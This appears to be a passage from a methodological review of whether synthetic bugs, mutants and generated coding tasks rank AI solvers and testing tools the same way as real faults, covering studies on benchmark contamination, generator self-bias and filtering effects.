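The example has 40 solvers, which is more than most builders can run. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, had results from 81 models on a safety benchmark, but only OpenAI (21) and Anthropic (11) had at least eight models each. To avoid false alarms, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference and used those to set the threshold. They still caution that methods for such small and related groups are not well established. A builder with only a dozen solvers would do better to group synthetic tasks by generator or fault type and calculate the uneven source effect for each group.

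Stewart and colleagues also found that most of the flagged items were no longer flagged once they matched models on scores for the same kind of request instead of overall scores. Checks of test-writing tasks should likewise match models on their ability to write tests. Otherwise, these tasks would appear unfair to a model family that is good at fixing bugs but poor at writing tests.

Even closely matched tasks can behave differently when compared individually. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with the English originals, treating language as the group. On average, it flagged 48.3% of the items in a maths benchmark and 31.8% in a general-knowledge one as behaving differently. The typical change in difficulty was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Two faults in the same file have less in common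 than a question and its translation, so a benchmark builder can reasonably hope that real and synthetic tasks will have similar average scores, but not that individual tasks will be interchangeable.

### Two kinds of bug in the same hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compares how often models miss two kinds of bug in the same designs. A model reads a specification and one module written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and judges whether the module is correct without running it. For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct module, a "real" buggy module, and a mutant in which a program had made one small change, such as swapping plus and minus. Twelve models judged all of these modules.

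| | Real bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 42 | 4 of 42 |
| Missed by the other eleven models | 19 of 462 | 5 of 462 |
| Missed by all twelve | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The models missed about three times as many real bugs as mutants. On average, the share of bugs they found was nearly 4 points higher for mutants. The gap was 12 points for Llama and 3 for the others, but most of the others had little room to improve. The odds of finding a mutant were 2.6 times the odds of finding a real bug for Llama and 3.9 times for the rest, so there is no evidence here that mutants favour Llama.

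The correct modules were the same in both comparisons, so we can learn little about synthetic tasks from the steady rate of false alarms. The rate is more useful as a measure of how much results vary when the modules stay the same. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected six of the 42 correct modules in one comparison and three in the other. The number of missed bugs changed by three or fewer for every model except Llama, so individual results are weak evidence. Mahmud found no significant change in accuracy for any single model after correcting for the number of tests.

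The twelve models rank in nearly the same order by accuracy on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But half of each accuracy score comes from the correct modules, and false alarms account for most of the differences between models. This is a reason to calculate source effects separately for each kind of error.

Mahmud reports that the pooled difference in missed bugs is significant (p < 0.001), using a test that treats the 504 pairs of judgements as independent. But the pairs come from twelve models judging the same 42 designs, and several models may miss the same well-hidden bug. If the pairs were independent, the difference of 3.8 points would have a standard error of at most 1.2 points. A correlation of 0.2 between models judging the same design would raise the standard error to about 2 points, and the difference would then be slightly less than two standard errors. The direction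 is plausible, since ten of the twelve models missed fewer mutants, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

All 42 "real" bugs in this comparison are failures of code-writing models, as are 97 of the 114 buggy modules in the full benchmark. Engineers planted the other 17 by hand. The 42 come from *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026), which collected model-written code that compiled but failed its tests. Zhu and Ranawat used these failures because they worried that mutations might introduce their own bias. The comparison is therefore between accidental and deliberate synthetic bugs, and human mistakes might differ from both.

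The code around the fault also differs. A mutant is a correct module with one small change, while a model-written module can differ from the reference throughout. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to see, whereas a model's mistake sits in code written to look right. Testing this would require putting the model's mistake into the reference module and changing nothing else.

### Preferred by engineers, but much harder for solvers

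*SWE-at-Scale* matched its synthetic bug-fixing tasks to SWE-bench Verified by having every generator work on the same files as the tasks in that benchmark. Four solvers attempted the resulting tasks three times, using the same agent software. Two of the synthetic sets came from the models trained on reversed fixes. The direct version writes the faulty change itself, while the described version describes the change for another model to make.

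Three engineers with at least three years' experience compared the issue and patch of each synthetic task with those of its real counterpart. Each engineer chose the task they would be more likely to meet in real development, and the majority decided. They chose the synthetic task in 55.9% of comparisons for the direct version and 61.2% for the described version, compared with about 50% if they had been unable to tell the two apart. The engineers found the synthetic tasks slightly more typical than the real ones, which is odd but not an obvious failure of realism.

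The solvers' scores were very different:

| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | Direct version | Described version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 97.0% | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 42.1% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.8% | 48.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6% | 31.7% | 16.8% |

The source effects range from −38 to −53 points for the direct version and from −53 to −60 for the described one. The engineers most often preferred the version whose scores were furthest from those on the real tasks. Patch size probably doesn't explain much of the drop, because the synthetic patches average about 19 changed lines, compared with 14 for the real ones.

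Some real tasks have no synthetic twin, because the generators did not produce a usable fault for every file. The direct version covers about 363 of the 500 real tasks and the described version about 470, but the real scores are for all 500. The missing twins cannot account for the drop in scores. Even if every real task that GPT-5.4-mini failed were among the 363, it would have passed 58% of those 363, far above its 31.7% on the synthetic twins.

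On the described version, the four solvers finish in the same order as on SWE-bench Verified, for a rank correlation of 1.0. On the direct version, DeepSeek moves from third place to first and the correlation is 0.4. Neither figure means much with four solvers, since nine of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of at least 0.4. GPT-5.4-mini is far behind on all three sets, so the perfect correlation depends on the order of the other three, which are within 4 points of one another on the described version. If GPT-5.4-mini is certain to finish last, the other three would match their SWE-bench Verified order by chance one time in six.

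The change in DeepSeek's position relative to Qwen is better evidence. DeepSeek trails by 5.2 points on the real tasks and leads by 4.0 on the direct version, a change of 9.2 points, or about three standard errors by Wang's rule. DeepSeek also leads Qwen by 8 to 16 points on three sets of simple model edits to the same files, including one that GPT-5.4-mini generated. This looks like a genuine uneven source effect, although the sets share files, so they aren't independent evidence.

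### Ceilings and memorised issues

The three leading solvers all pass more than 90% of SWE-bench Verified, so its ceiling may be hiding differences between them. On the direct version of the synthetic tasks, DeepSeek scored 48%. If the synthetic tasks were simply harder for everyone, Qwen's log-odds lead over DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified would have put it at about 73%, but it scored 44%. The ceiling explains why the leaders' scores are so close on the real tasks, but not why their order changed.

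The ceiling makes the ranking on real tasks depend on very few tasks. Qwen leads DeepSeek by 26 tasks out of 500, and some of those may be faulty. OpenAI's audit implied that at least 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that reject correct answers. Qwen fails only about 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. It may have found the expected details in the surrounding code or guessed them, but it may also have seen the answers in training.

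There is considerable evidence that models remember SWE-bench Verified. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models a task's identifier and a few facts from the issue, without access to the code. Each model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall parts of the patch or the tests for more than 18%. Some of this apparent recall may be good guessing, however. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models identified the paths of the relevant files up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time for files from outside it.

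A solver that remembers an answer might have solved the task without it. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the ten best scores. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, and by more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. A drop of 11.8% would take Qwen from 97% to about 86%, still more than 40 points above its score on the direct version. The estimate comes from older solvers, and newer ones may have memorised more, but the effect of memorisation would have to be several times as large to explain the whole gap.

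Memorisation could still explain the change in order if Qwen and GLM remember more of the real tasks than DeepSeek does. *SWE-at-Scale* also ran the solvers on DeepSWE, a set of 113 expert-written tasks whose solutions had never been part of the public projects. GLM scored 63.4%, Qwen 58.7% and DeepSeek 54.4%. DeepSeek came third again on tasks that are much harder to have memorised, which suggests that the synthetic faults cause the unevenness. With so few tasks, though, the 4-point gap between Qwen and DeepSeek could easily be chance. Memorisation can also help on the synthetic tasks, because a solver that remembers the correct public file can restore it.

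A builder can reduce this uncertainty by removing real tasks that show signs of memorisation before calculating any source effects. Raghavendra and colleagues note that Anthropic similarly excludes such problems when it reports Claude Opus 4.7's scores on SWE-bench Verified. The builder should also remove the synthetic twins of those tasks to keep the design matched. Real issues that developers resolved after the solvers' training ended would be an even better reference, since the solvers cannot have seen the fixes.

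## What research on artificial bugs found about rankings

Software-testing researchers faced a shortage of real bugs decades before benchmarks for coding agents existed. They needed programs with known bugs to compare test suites or debugging tools, but real bugs were slow to collect, so many researchers planted artificial ones. Some later checked whether artificial bugs led to the same conclusions as real ones. Much of this work predates language models, but it includes comparisons based on hundreds of real bugs.

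### Mutants and coupling

A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change, such as the kind rule-based mutation makes. A test catches a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it catches.

Mutation scores are useful for judging test suites only if mutants are coupled to real faults, meaning that tests which catch the mutants also catch the faults. For the date library that crashes on 29 February, one mutant of the repaired code might give February 28 days in every year. The obvious test for this mutant uses 29 February, so it would also have exposed the crash. A mutant in the time-zone code is unlikely to be coupled to the crash, because a test can catch it with any date.

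Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. But all their real faults came from one program of about 6,000 lines, and a later study of the same program found only a weak relationship.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) was a much larger study, with 357 real bugs from five Java projects and about 230,000 mutants of the repaired code. For each bug, the researchers checked whether a test that exposed it also caught a mutant that the developers' other tests had missed. It did for 73% of the bugs. This result is slightly weaker than coupling, because a developer trying to catch the extra mutant might have written a different test.

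Some of these tests caught more mutants because they ran code that no earlier test had run. Of the 258 tests that ran no new lines, 59% still caught at least one extra mutant.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites with automatic tools. For 194 of the real bugs, some of these suites caught the bug and others missed it. The suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. In four of the five projects, the mutation score was also a significantly better guide to catching real bugs than statement coverage, which is much like the line coverage that SWE-Compass uses to grade test writing. Benchmark builders could therefore grade test-writing tasks better by running the solver's tests on mutants, much as OmniCode runs them on bad patches.

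Mutants would still miss some kinds of bugs. For 95 of the 357 bugs, the developers' new tests caught no extra mutants. Better mutation rules could have helped with 32 of these. In one, the developer had called a function that finds the first dot in a name instead of one that finds the last, and a rule that swaps similar functions could produce the same kind of mistake. Just and colleagues saw no suitable rule for the other 63. In 37 of those, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to change or rewrite it, so a solver's tests could catch every mutant and still miss a mistake of this kind.

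### Ten claims about fault-localisation tools

Just and colleagues warned that nobody knew whether bug-locating tools would perform equally well on mutants and real faults. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, using a later version of the same bug collection, Defects4J.

A fault-localisation tool takes a program with at least one failing test and ranks its statements from most to least suspicious. Researchers score the tool by the percentage of the program's statements a programmer must read, working down the list, to reach the fault, so a lower score is better.

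Pearson and colleagues compared seven tools. Five of them count how many failing and passing tests run each statement. One of the five, Ochiai, calculates suspicion as

f / √( F × (f + p) )

where f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the statement, and F is the total number of failing tests. If the program has one failing test, a statement that only this test runs scores 1. A statement that three passing tests also run scores 1/√4, or 0.5. The other two tools, Metallaxis and MUSE, make small changes to each statement and observe which tests then behave differently.

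To create artificial faults, the team mutated the statements that developers had changed when they fixed the real ones. Both kinds of fault were therefore in the same places, as in a matched design. This gave 2,995 artificial faults for 310 real ones. The average scores were:

| Tool | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 4.32% | 7.53% |
| Op2 | 5.03% | 4.76% |
| DStar | 5.10% | 4.04% |
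| Ochiai | 5.14% | 4.05% |
| Barinel | 5.62% | 4.16% |
| Tarantula | 5.69% | 4.29% |
| MUSE | 7.81% | 20.61% |

Pearson and colleagues then checked ten claims from earlier papers that one tool was better than another. Seven held on the artificial faults, though the differences were small. None held on the real faults. Four were reversed, and the other six differences were not statistically significant. They concluded that artificial faults are not useful for predicting which tools perform best on real ones.

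The count of ten slightly overstates the disagreement. Two of the four reversals concern claims in favour of MUSE that had already failed on artificial faults, so the results on artificial and real faults agreed for those two claims. But the table also supports the conclusion. The seven tools form 21 pairs, and 12 of them have the same order in both columns. Six of these are comparisons among DStar, Ochiai, Barinel and Tarantula, which work in similar ways and have similar scores. The other six compare MUSE, which is last in both columns, with each of the other tools. The remaining nine pairs all involve Metallaxis or Op2, and all nine change order. Metallaxis ranked first on artificial faults but sixth on real ones.

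Pearson and colleagues averaged the artificial faults that belonged to each real one, which left 310 results of each kind. The differences on artificial faults remained significant, so the smaller number of real faults doesn't explain why so many differences lost significance on real faults.

A better explanation is that the artificial faults suited Metallaxis and MUSE, the two tools that make small changes to the code. Suppose the fault turned a + b into a − b. When Metallaxis changes the operator in that statement, one of its attempts restores a + b, and the failing tests pass, which points to the fault. Almost no real fault can be undone by one such change. About 10% of the real faults also involved statements that these tools could not change, which went to the bottom of the list. Metallaxis and MUSE did worse on real faults than on artificial ones, while the other five tools did better.

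The ranking also depends on how the tools are scored. Metallaxis located 168 of the real faults better than Ochiai did and only 124 worse, but a few very bad results greatly worsened its average. When Pearson and colleagues ranked the seven tools on each fault and averaged the ranks, Metallaxis came first on the real faults. A benchmark builder should therefore decide how to score solvers before comparing real and synthetic tasks.

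These two studies used largely the same real bugs and the same mutation program, but one used the mutants to judge test suites and the other to judge fault-localisation tools. A test responds only to how a fault changes the program's behaviour. A fault-localisation tool can also use the fault's form and its position in the code. So can a language model that repairs bugs, because it reads the code as well as running the tests. It might simply spot a swapped operator, as Mahmud suggested for the hardware mutants. The favourable results of Just and colleagues are therefore more relevant to grading a solver's tests, while the fault-localisation results are more relevant to bug-fixing tasks.

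### Injected vulnerabilities

Security researchers have a similar problem when they compare fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs and recording which ones crash it. LAVA, a system from 2016, plants large numbers of flaws automatically. It runs a program on an ordinary input and looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then picks a point that the run reached and adds code there that corrupts the program's memory if those bytes contain a particular number.

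LAVA's developers used it to build LAVA-M, a benchmark of four small programs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes LAVA-M as a popular choice for comparing fuzzers, but notes that fairly simple techniques can find all of its bugs. LAVA's developers had said that a large part of their future work would be on realism. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) notes that LAVA concentrates on one type of flaw, the buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for some data.

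In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Some of these programs also contained publicly reported real vulnerabilities, 50 in total. The fuzzers found many planted bugs but none of the 50 real ones.

Part of the reason is that LAVA can only plant a bug in code that its ordinary input reaches, so the bugs cluster along the path that fuzzers explore most easily. Another weakness is that the secret numbers that trigger many of the bugs appear as constants in the compiled program. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs in one comparison, but it found 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of those constants. A fuzzer could thus improve its score more than fortyfold without finding any of the real vulnerabilities.

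A later version of LAVA made the trigger depend on three input values, for example by requiring that x × y − z equal a given number. Some fuzzers set x and y to zero, which turned the equation back into a comparison with one number. Builders of coding tasks could have the same problem if they make a fault more complex but leave an easy way to bypass the added complexity.

The experiment shows that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones, but every fuzzer scored zero on the real vulnerabilities, so we can't tell whether planted bugs rank fuzzers correctly. According to *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022), other analyses found that LAVA's bugs were not coupled to real reported vulnerabilities and that fuzzers tended to overfit to them.

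The same bugs were even less useful for comparing static analysers, which look for flaws without running the program. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) describes a test of two leading analysers on 69 versions of one program, each containing one LAVA bug. Neither analyser reported any of the planted bugs, so the benchmark couldn't show which was better. The paper still credits LAVA with advancing fuzzing. Other synthetic bugs have been too easy for static analysers. Pearson and colleagues cite an older experiment in which five analysers had an average accuracy of 46% on synthetic bugs and 20% on real ones.

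### Mutants in deep-learning systems

Newer research tries to make mutants more realistic. In a deep-learning system, a developer's mistake is often in the training data or training script, so it affects the finished model only through training. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared two ways of imitating such mistakes. Researchers create a pre-training mutant by adding a fault to the data or script, such as some wrong labels, and retraining the model. They create a post-training mutant by altering a finished model directly, for example by changing its weights.

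Training is partly random, so they trained each version several times and estimated how likely each test input was to expose the fault. They then measured coupling, which is high when the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. A second measure, behavioural similarity, also accounts for inputs that expose the real fault but not the mutant. A mutant that fails on only a few of the inputs that expose the real fault can therefore be strongly coupled to it without being very similar.

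Pre-training mutants did better than post-training mutants on both measures across four collections of real bugs, but they take much longer to produce because each one needs new training runs. Ahmed and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which post-training mutants were about 60 and 150 times faster to produce. BugPilot's feature additions involve a similar trade-off.

### Mutants written by language models

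Language models can also write mutants that fixed rules would never produce. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared mutants from both sources using 851 real Java bugs. They checked whether the tests that expose each bug also caught a mutant of the repaired code. The tests did for 91.1% of the bugs with the best combination of model and prompt, compared with 66.9% and 40.1% for two rule-based programs, Major and PIT.

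The models also produced more unusable mutants. Of GPT-4o's mutants, 76.4% compiled and 7.8% were duplicates, compared with 97.6% and none for Major. This matters little to a benchmark builder, who can discard the unusable mutants automatically.

A high detection rate is easier to achieve than it sounds, because even an empty function body will probably fail the test that exposes the real bug. A stricter measure compares all the tests that fail on the mutant with all those that fail on the real bug. It uses the Ochiai formula in a slightly different form:

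similarity = (tests that fail on both) / √( tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the real bug )

The result is 1 if exactly the same tests fail and 0 if they have none in common.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used both measures to assess a system called SMART. For each piece of code, SMART searches 130,000 real bug fixes for similar examples and shows them to a model. The researchers had also fine-tuned most of the models on 13,760 mutants coupled with real bugs. On 1,991 real bugs, SMART's detection rate was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% for the prompt from the 2024 study. Its average similarity was only 0.38, up from 0.26. If a real bug makes one test fail, a mutant with a similarity of 0.38 makes that test and six others fail. Nearly every real bug had a mutant that its tests could catch, but the average mutant still behaved quite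 differently from the bug.

Neither study used its mutants as a benchmark for debugging tools. SMART's mutants helped MUSE and Metallaxis locate real bugs, but the mutants were part of those tools. A benchmark builder can use coupling and similarity to choose between generators, but has to measure separately whether the resulting tasks rank solvers correctly.

### The share of comparisons that agree

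*Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2018) proposed a simple measure of this, synthetic ranking agreement, for organisations that want outside help with private data. The organisation publishes a synthetic copy of its data, and researchers use the copy to decide which method works best. The copy is useful if their comparisons would give the same results on the real data.

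With R and S again standing for a solver's scores on real and synthetic tasks, k solvers form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the measure is the share of pairs with the same order on both:

agreement = (number of pairs i, j for which (R_i − R_j) × (S_i − S_j) > 0) / (k(k − 1)/2)

If the synthetic scores were unrelated to the real ones, the agreement would be about 0.5. For the seven fault-localisation tools, it is 12/21, or 0.57. For the four solvers in the *SWE-at-Scale* experiments, it is 4/6 on the direct version and 6/6 on the described version.

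Jordon and colleagues count all pairs of solvers, not only whether the same one comes first, because people rarely choose among every option at once. Someone developing a coding agent tries a change, keeps it if the score improves, and then tries another. A benchmark that gets many of these small comparisons wrong will mislead the developer, even if it identifies the best agent on a public leaderboard.

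The result depends on which solvers the builder includes. Jordon and colleagues warn that several variants of one method can distort it. For example, without the fault-localisation tools Barinel and Tarantula, which rank just below DStar and Ochiai on both kinds of fault, only five of the ten remaining pairs agree. Five versions of the same model could distort the measure in a coding benchmark in the same way.

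### Agreement between two real sets

Two sets of real tasks will not always rank solvers the same way either. Suppose solver A's true pass rate is 3 points higher than solver B's, and both pass about 40% of tasks. By Wang's rule from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, the standard error of A's measured lead on 100 tasks is about 4.9 points, so A scores higher about 73% of the time. Two such sets agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). With 500 tasks in each set, they agree about 84% of the time. An agreement of 0.8 between real and synthetic tasks could therefore be poor or excellent, depending on the solvers and the number of tasks.

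In *Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?*, Kang (2022) measured this baseline directly. Person re-identification means finding images of the same person from different cameras. Kang ran ten algorithms on three real image collections and one synthetic collection, in which computer-generated figures wore clothes copied from real photographs. Kang compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which equals twice the ranking agreement minus 1 when there are no ties.

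The average τ was 0.870 between two real collections and 0.866 between a real collection and the synthetic one. Ignoring the few ties, two real collections ordered about 93.5% of algorithm pairs the same way, and a real collection and the synthetic one did so for about 93.3%. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so about three pairs changed order in either case. Without the comparison between real collections, a reader might have attributed all three changes to the synthetic images.

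Kang concluded that the synthetic collection was statistically the same as the real ones for comparing algorithms. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the test was weak. It compared nine values of τ with twelve others and would have detected a difference only if the two distributions were about 60 percentage points apart at some value of τ. The values also came from the same algorithms and image collections, so they weren't independent. An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance would have been more convincing.

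The algorithms were also easy to rank. In one experiment, the worst put the right person first in 6% of searches and the best in 47%. Coding agents at the top of a leaderboard usually score much closer together, and even two real sets can rank them differently, as R2E-Gym and SWE-bench Verified did with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. A builder should therefore calculate the baseline on the same solvers, using two real sets that match the compared sets in category and are similar in size. A builder with only one real set can split it in half, but the halves' rankings will agree less often because each half is smaller.

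### Perfect agreement with different errors

Models may rank in the same order on real and synthetic tasks but still score differently. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on finding road debris in 76 real and 200 synthetic drone images. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but all four scored 0.08 to 0.21 lower on the synthetic images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their errors differed between the sets. The weakest model, Rex-Omni, reported about two false objects per real image and ten per synthetic one, while finding about as many true objects in each.

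The two sets agreed on all six comparisons between models, but only three of the comparisons were clear enough to rule out chance on both sets. All three were between the leader, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and another model, so the experiment supports the choice of winner much better than the order of the rest. In a second case in the same paper, with different models and images, one detector led the others by only 1 to 2 points on real images but trailed them by 5 to 13 points on synthetic ones.

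## Errors introduced by the generator, the filters and the grader

Solvers can score differently on real and synthetic tasks because artificial faults differ from developers' faults, or because of errors in how the tasks were generated, filtered or graded. A generator can make tasks that suit its own family of models, a filter can remove tasks that some solvers would have passed, and a grader can mark solutions incorrectly. These errors often affect some solvers more than others, so they can change a ranking. They can also cancel out, so that a flawed synthetic set happens to give the same scores as the real one.

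### Models that attempt tasks they made

A model may score higher on tasks it generated than its ability warrants. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this bias for seven models in maths and language understanding. To account for differences in benchmark difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of reference models. They defined self-bias as this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the ratio on a human-written one. It averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a bias of 0.103 adds about 6 percentage points to a model's score.

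To find the causes of the bias, Yuan and colleagues had the model do one part of the benchmark's creation at a time. In maths, the bias was 0.021 when the model reworded human questions, 0.025 when it chose what to ask, and 0.092 when it supplied the answers to human questions. A model that puts a wrong answer in the answer key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the benchmark then counts the mistake as correct.

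This cause should hardly affect synthetic bugs, because developers wrote the correct code and the tests, but it matters for code-understanding tasks, where a model often writes the reference answer.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied models that both write the test and grade it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages with little training data, including Bemba and Aymara, and graded all three models' translations into English. On average, each model ranked itself first and placed itself 0.26 to 0.55 ranks higher than the other two models placed it. When an independent program graded the translations instead, the bias fell to 0.09 to 0.24 ranks, so both writing the test and grading it contributed to the bias.

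The bias was much smaller when the texts were in English, at most 0.15 ranks in either direction. The researchers attribute this to models falling back on a few habitual patterns in languages they know poorly, with each model handling its own patterns best. The bias is probably also small for Python, but it may be larger for a rarely used programming language. The researchers also found that texts were easier to translate when the model writing them had to produce a reference translation at the same time, apparently because it avoided what it could not translate. A generator that must supply both a request and a working solution might likewise avoid difficult programming tasks.

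*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models as judges. Each item is a pair of conversations, one with a planted flaw, and the judge has to identify the worse conversation, the faulty turn and the type of flaw. The paper compares two generators, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. When GPT-5.5 generated the conversations, it ranked second of 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 generated them, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979.

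The second set had only 107 useful pairs, compared with 652 in the first, so the exact number of places moved is uncertain. But chance would have changed the other 19 judges' ranks too, and is unlikely to explain two large moves, both in the expected direction.

The rank correlation for all 21 judges was still 0.917, even though one judge had moved five places and another eight. DevBench's correlation of at least 0.91 between generators therefore doesn't rule out similar shifts for individual models. A builder should check the generator's own rank as well as the overall correlation.

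### The own-task advantage in coding

None of these three studies tested coding agents, but the results in *SWE-at-Scale* allow a rough check. Two of its solvers, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also generated faults, both by editing code (LLM-Modify) and by rewriting it (LLM-Rewrite).

| Method | Solver | GPT-5.4-mini's faults | DeepSeek's faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model edit | GPT-5.4-mini | 56.04% | 35.82% |
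| Model edit | DeepSeek | 75.17% | 79.85% |
| Model rewrite | GPT-5.4-mini | 31.86% | 25.14% |
| Model rewrite | DeepSeek | 60.66% | 67.80% |

For two models A and B that both make and solve tasks, the combined own-task advantage is

(A on A's tasks − A on B's tasks) + (B on B's tasks − B on A's tasks)

DeepSeek leads GPT-5.4-mini by 44 points on the model edits DeepSeek made but by only 19 on those GPT-5.4-mini made, a difference of about 25 points (20.2 + 4.7). For rewrites, the corresponding difference is about 14 points (6.7 + 7.1). If one generator's tasks are easier by the same number of points for both solvers, that does not affect either figure.

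The other two solvers, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, scored 2 points higher on average on GPT-5.4-mini's edits than on DeepSeek's, so GPT-5.4-mini's edits were probably slightly easier. After adjusting for that, the 25 points split into an advantage of about 18 for GPT-5.4-mini and 7 for DeepSeek. The same calculation for rewrites gives about 8 and 6.

If each set had about 250 tasks, the standard error of the combined advantage would be a little over 4 points by Wang's rule. Both results would then be too large to be due to chance, but they could reflect which files produced tasks for each set. Although the generators started from the same files, each had only five attempts per file to produce a usable fault, so the surviving tasks differ. A model may produce usable faults mainly in code it understands, and it will also be better at repairing that code. Comparing only the files where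 both generators succeeded would remove this difference.

No solver received an issue text that it had written itself, so familiar wording is not the explanation. But the two solvers may therefore have received different descriptions of the same fault, which could have affected their scores.

The advantage may extend to related models. Qwen3.8-Flash solved 72.8% of the rewrites by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the same family, about 17 points more than on either of the other generators' rewrites. GLM, unrelated to all three generators, scored only 1 to 3 points higher on the Qwen rewrites. But a model's advantage on its own tasks isn't always the strongest influence. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek also did better on Qwen3.5-9B's rewrites than on their own, and in the BugPilot results, Claude Sonnet 4 had no visible advantage over GPT-5 on its own tasks.

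### Choosing and mixing generators

The simplest protection is to use a generator from a model family that the benchmark won't evaluate. This is difficult for a public leaderboard, because any developer may submit a model later. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, evaluates its own generator but notes the generator's advantage beside its score. Publishing separate scores for each generator's tasks would let readers estimate the advantage.

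Mixing several generators also helps. In maths, Yuan and colleagues had the generators share topics, reword one another's questions and reconsider their answers after seeing the others'. This lowered the average self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100, and pooling the questions from several generators then lowered it to 0.022. In a separate comparison, an equal mix of questions from three generators had a bias of 0.031, and an equal mix from seven had a bias of 0.008. Adding questions without adding generators made no difference.

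Mixing reduces a solver's advantage on tasks it made but doesn't remove it. A solver that made a third of the tasks keeps about a third of its advantage over a solver that made none. Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias further by giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the pool, though their full method used about 30% more tokens. The weighting is risky if most of the generators share a bias, because it then gives them more weight than the one that differs.

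### Dropping tasks that are too easy or too hard

Many benchmark builders run a panel of models on candidate tasks and drop the tasks that every model passes or every model fails. This filtering changes scores, and it can affect panel models differently from other solvers.

In an invented example, three equally able solvers attempt 1,000 tasks. All three pass 300 easy tasks and fail 200 very hard ones. On each of the other 500, every solver has an independent 60% chance of passing, so each scores about 60% overall. Two of them form the panel, and their filtering results also serve as their benchmark scores.

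| Tasks the builder drops | Tasks left | Panel models | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Those both panel models passed | 520 | 23% | 37% |
| Those neither panel model passed | 720 | 83% | 77% |
| Both groups | 240 | 50% | 60% |

Dropping the easy tasks removes 480 passes from each panel model but only 408 from the outsider, which had failed 72 of those tasks. Dropping the hard tasks helps the panel models, because they had failed all of them while the outsider had passed 48. Together, the two filters put the panel models 10 points behind the outsider, even though all are equally able.

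Some of this penalty is due to chance, and the builder can remove that part by running the panel models again after filtering. But if the panel models and the outside model are consistently good at different things, some of the penalty will remain.

A larger panel should reduce the problem, because fewer tasks are then kept or discarded through one model's luck. Published checks have found small effects. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about workplace documents, discarded tasks that all three panel models had solved. Two strong models from outside the panel attempted 102 of the discarded tasks and solved 92% and 95% of them, compared with 59% and 50% of the tasks that were kept. The discarded tasks were therefore easy for most strong models, and only a few suited the panel in particular.

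Huang and colleagues dropped 969 of 2,665 questions because all seven panel models had answered them correctly. A model from outside the panel scored 1.2 points below the panel's average on the full set and 1.1 points above it on the remaining questions. This shift is in the direction expected from the example, but it is no larger than the sampling error.

They also ran a leave-one-out test, which a benchmark builder can copy without new model runs. They selected questions using six of the models, scored the seventh on that selection, and repeated this for other models. The omitted models ranked in the same order as on the full set, except for one near-tie.

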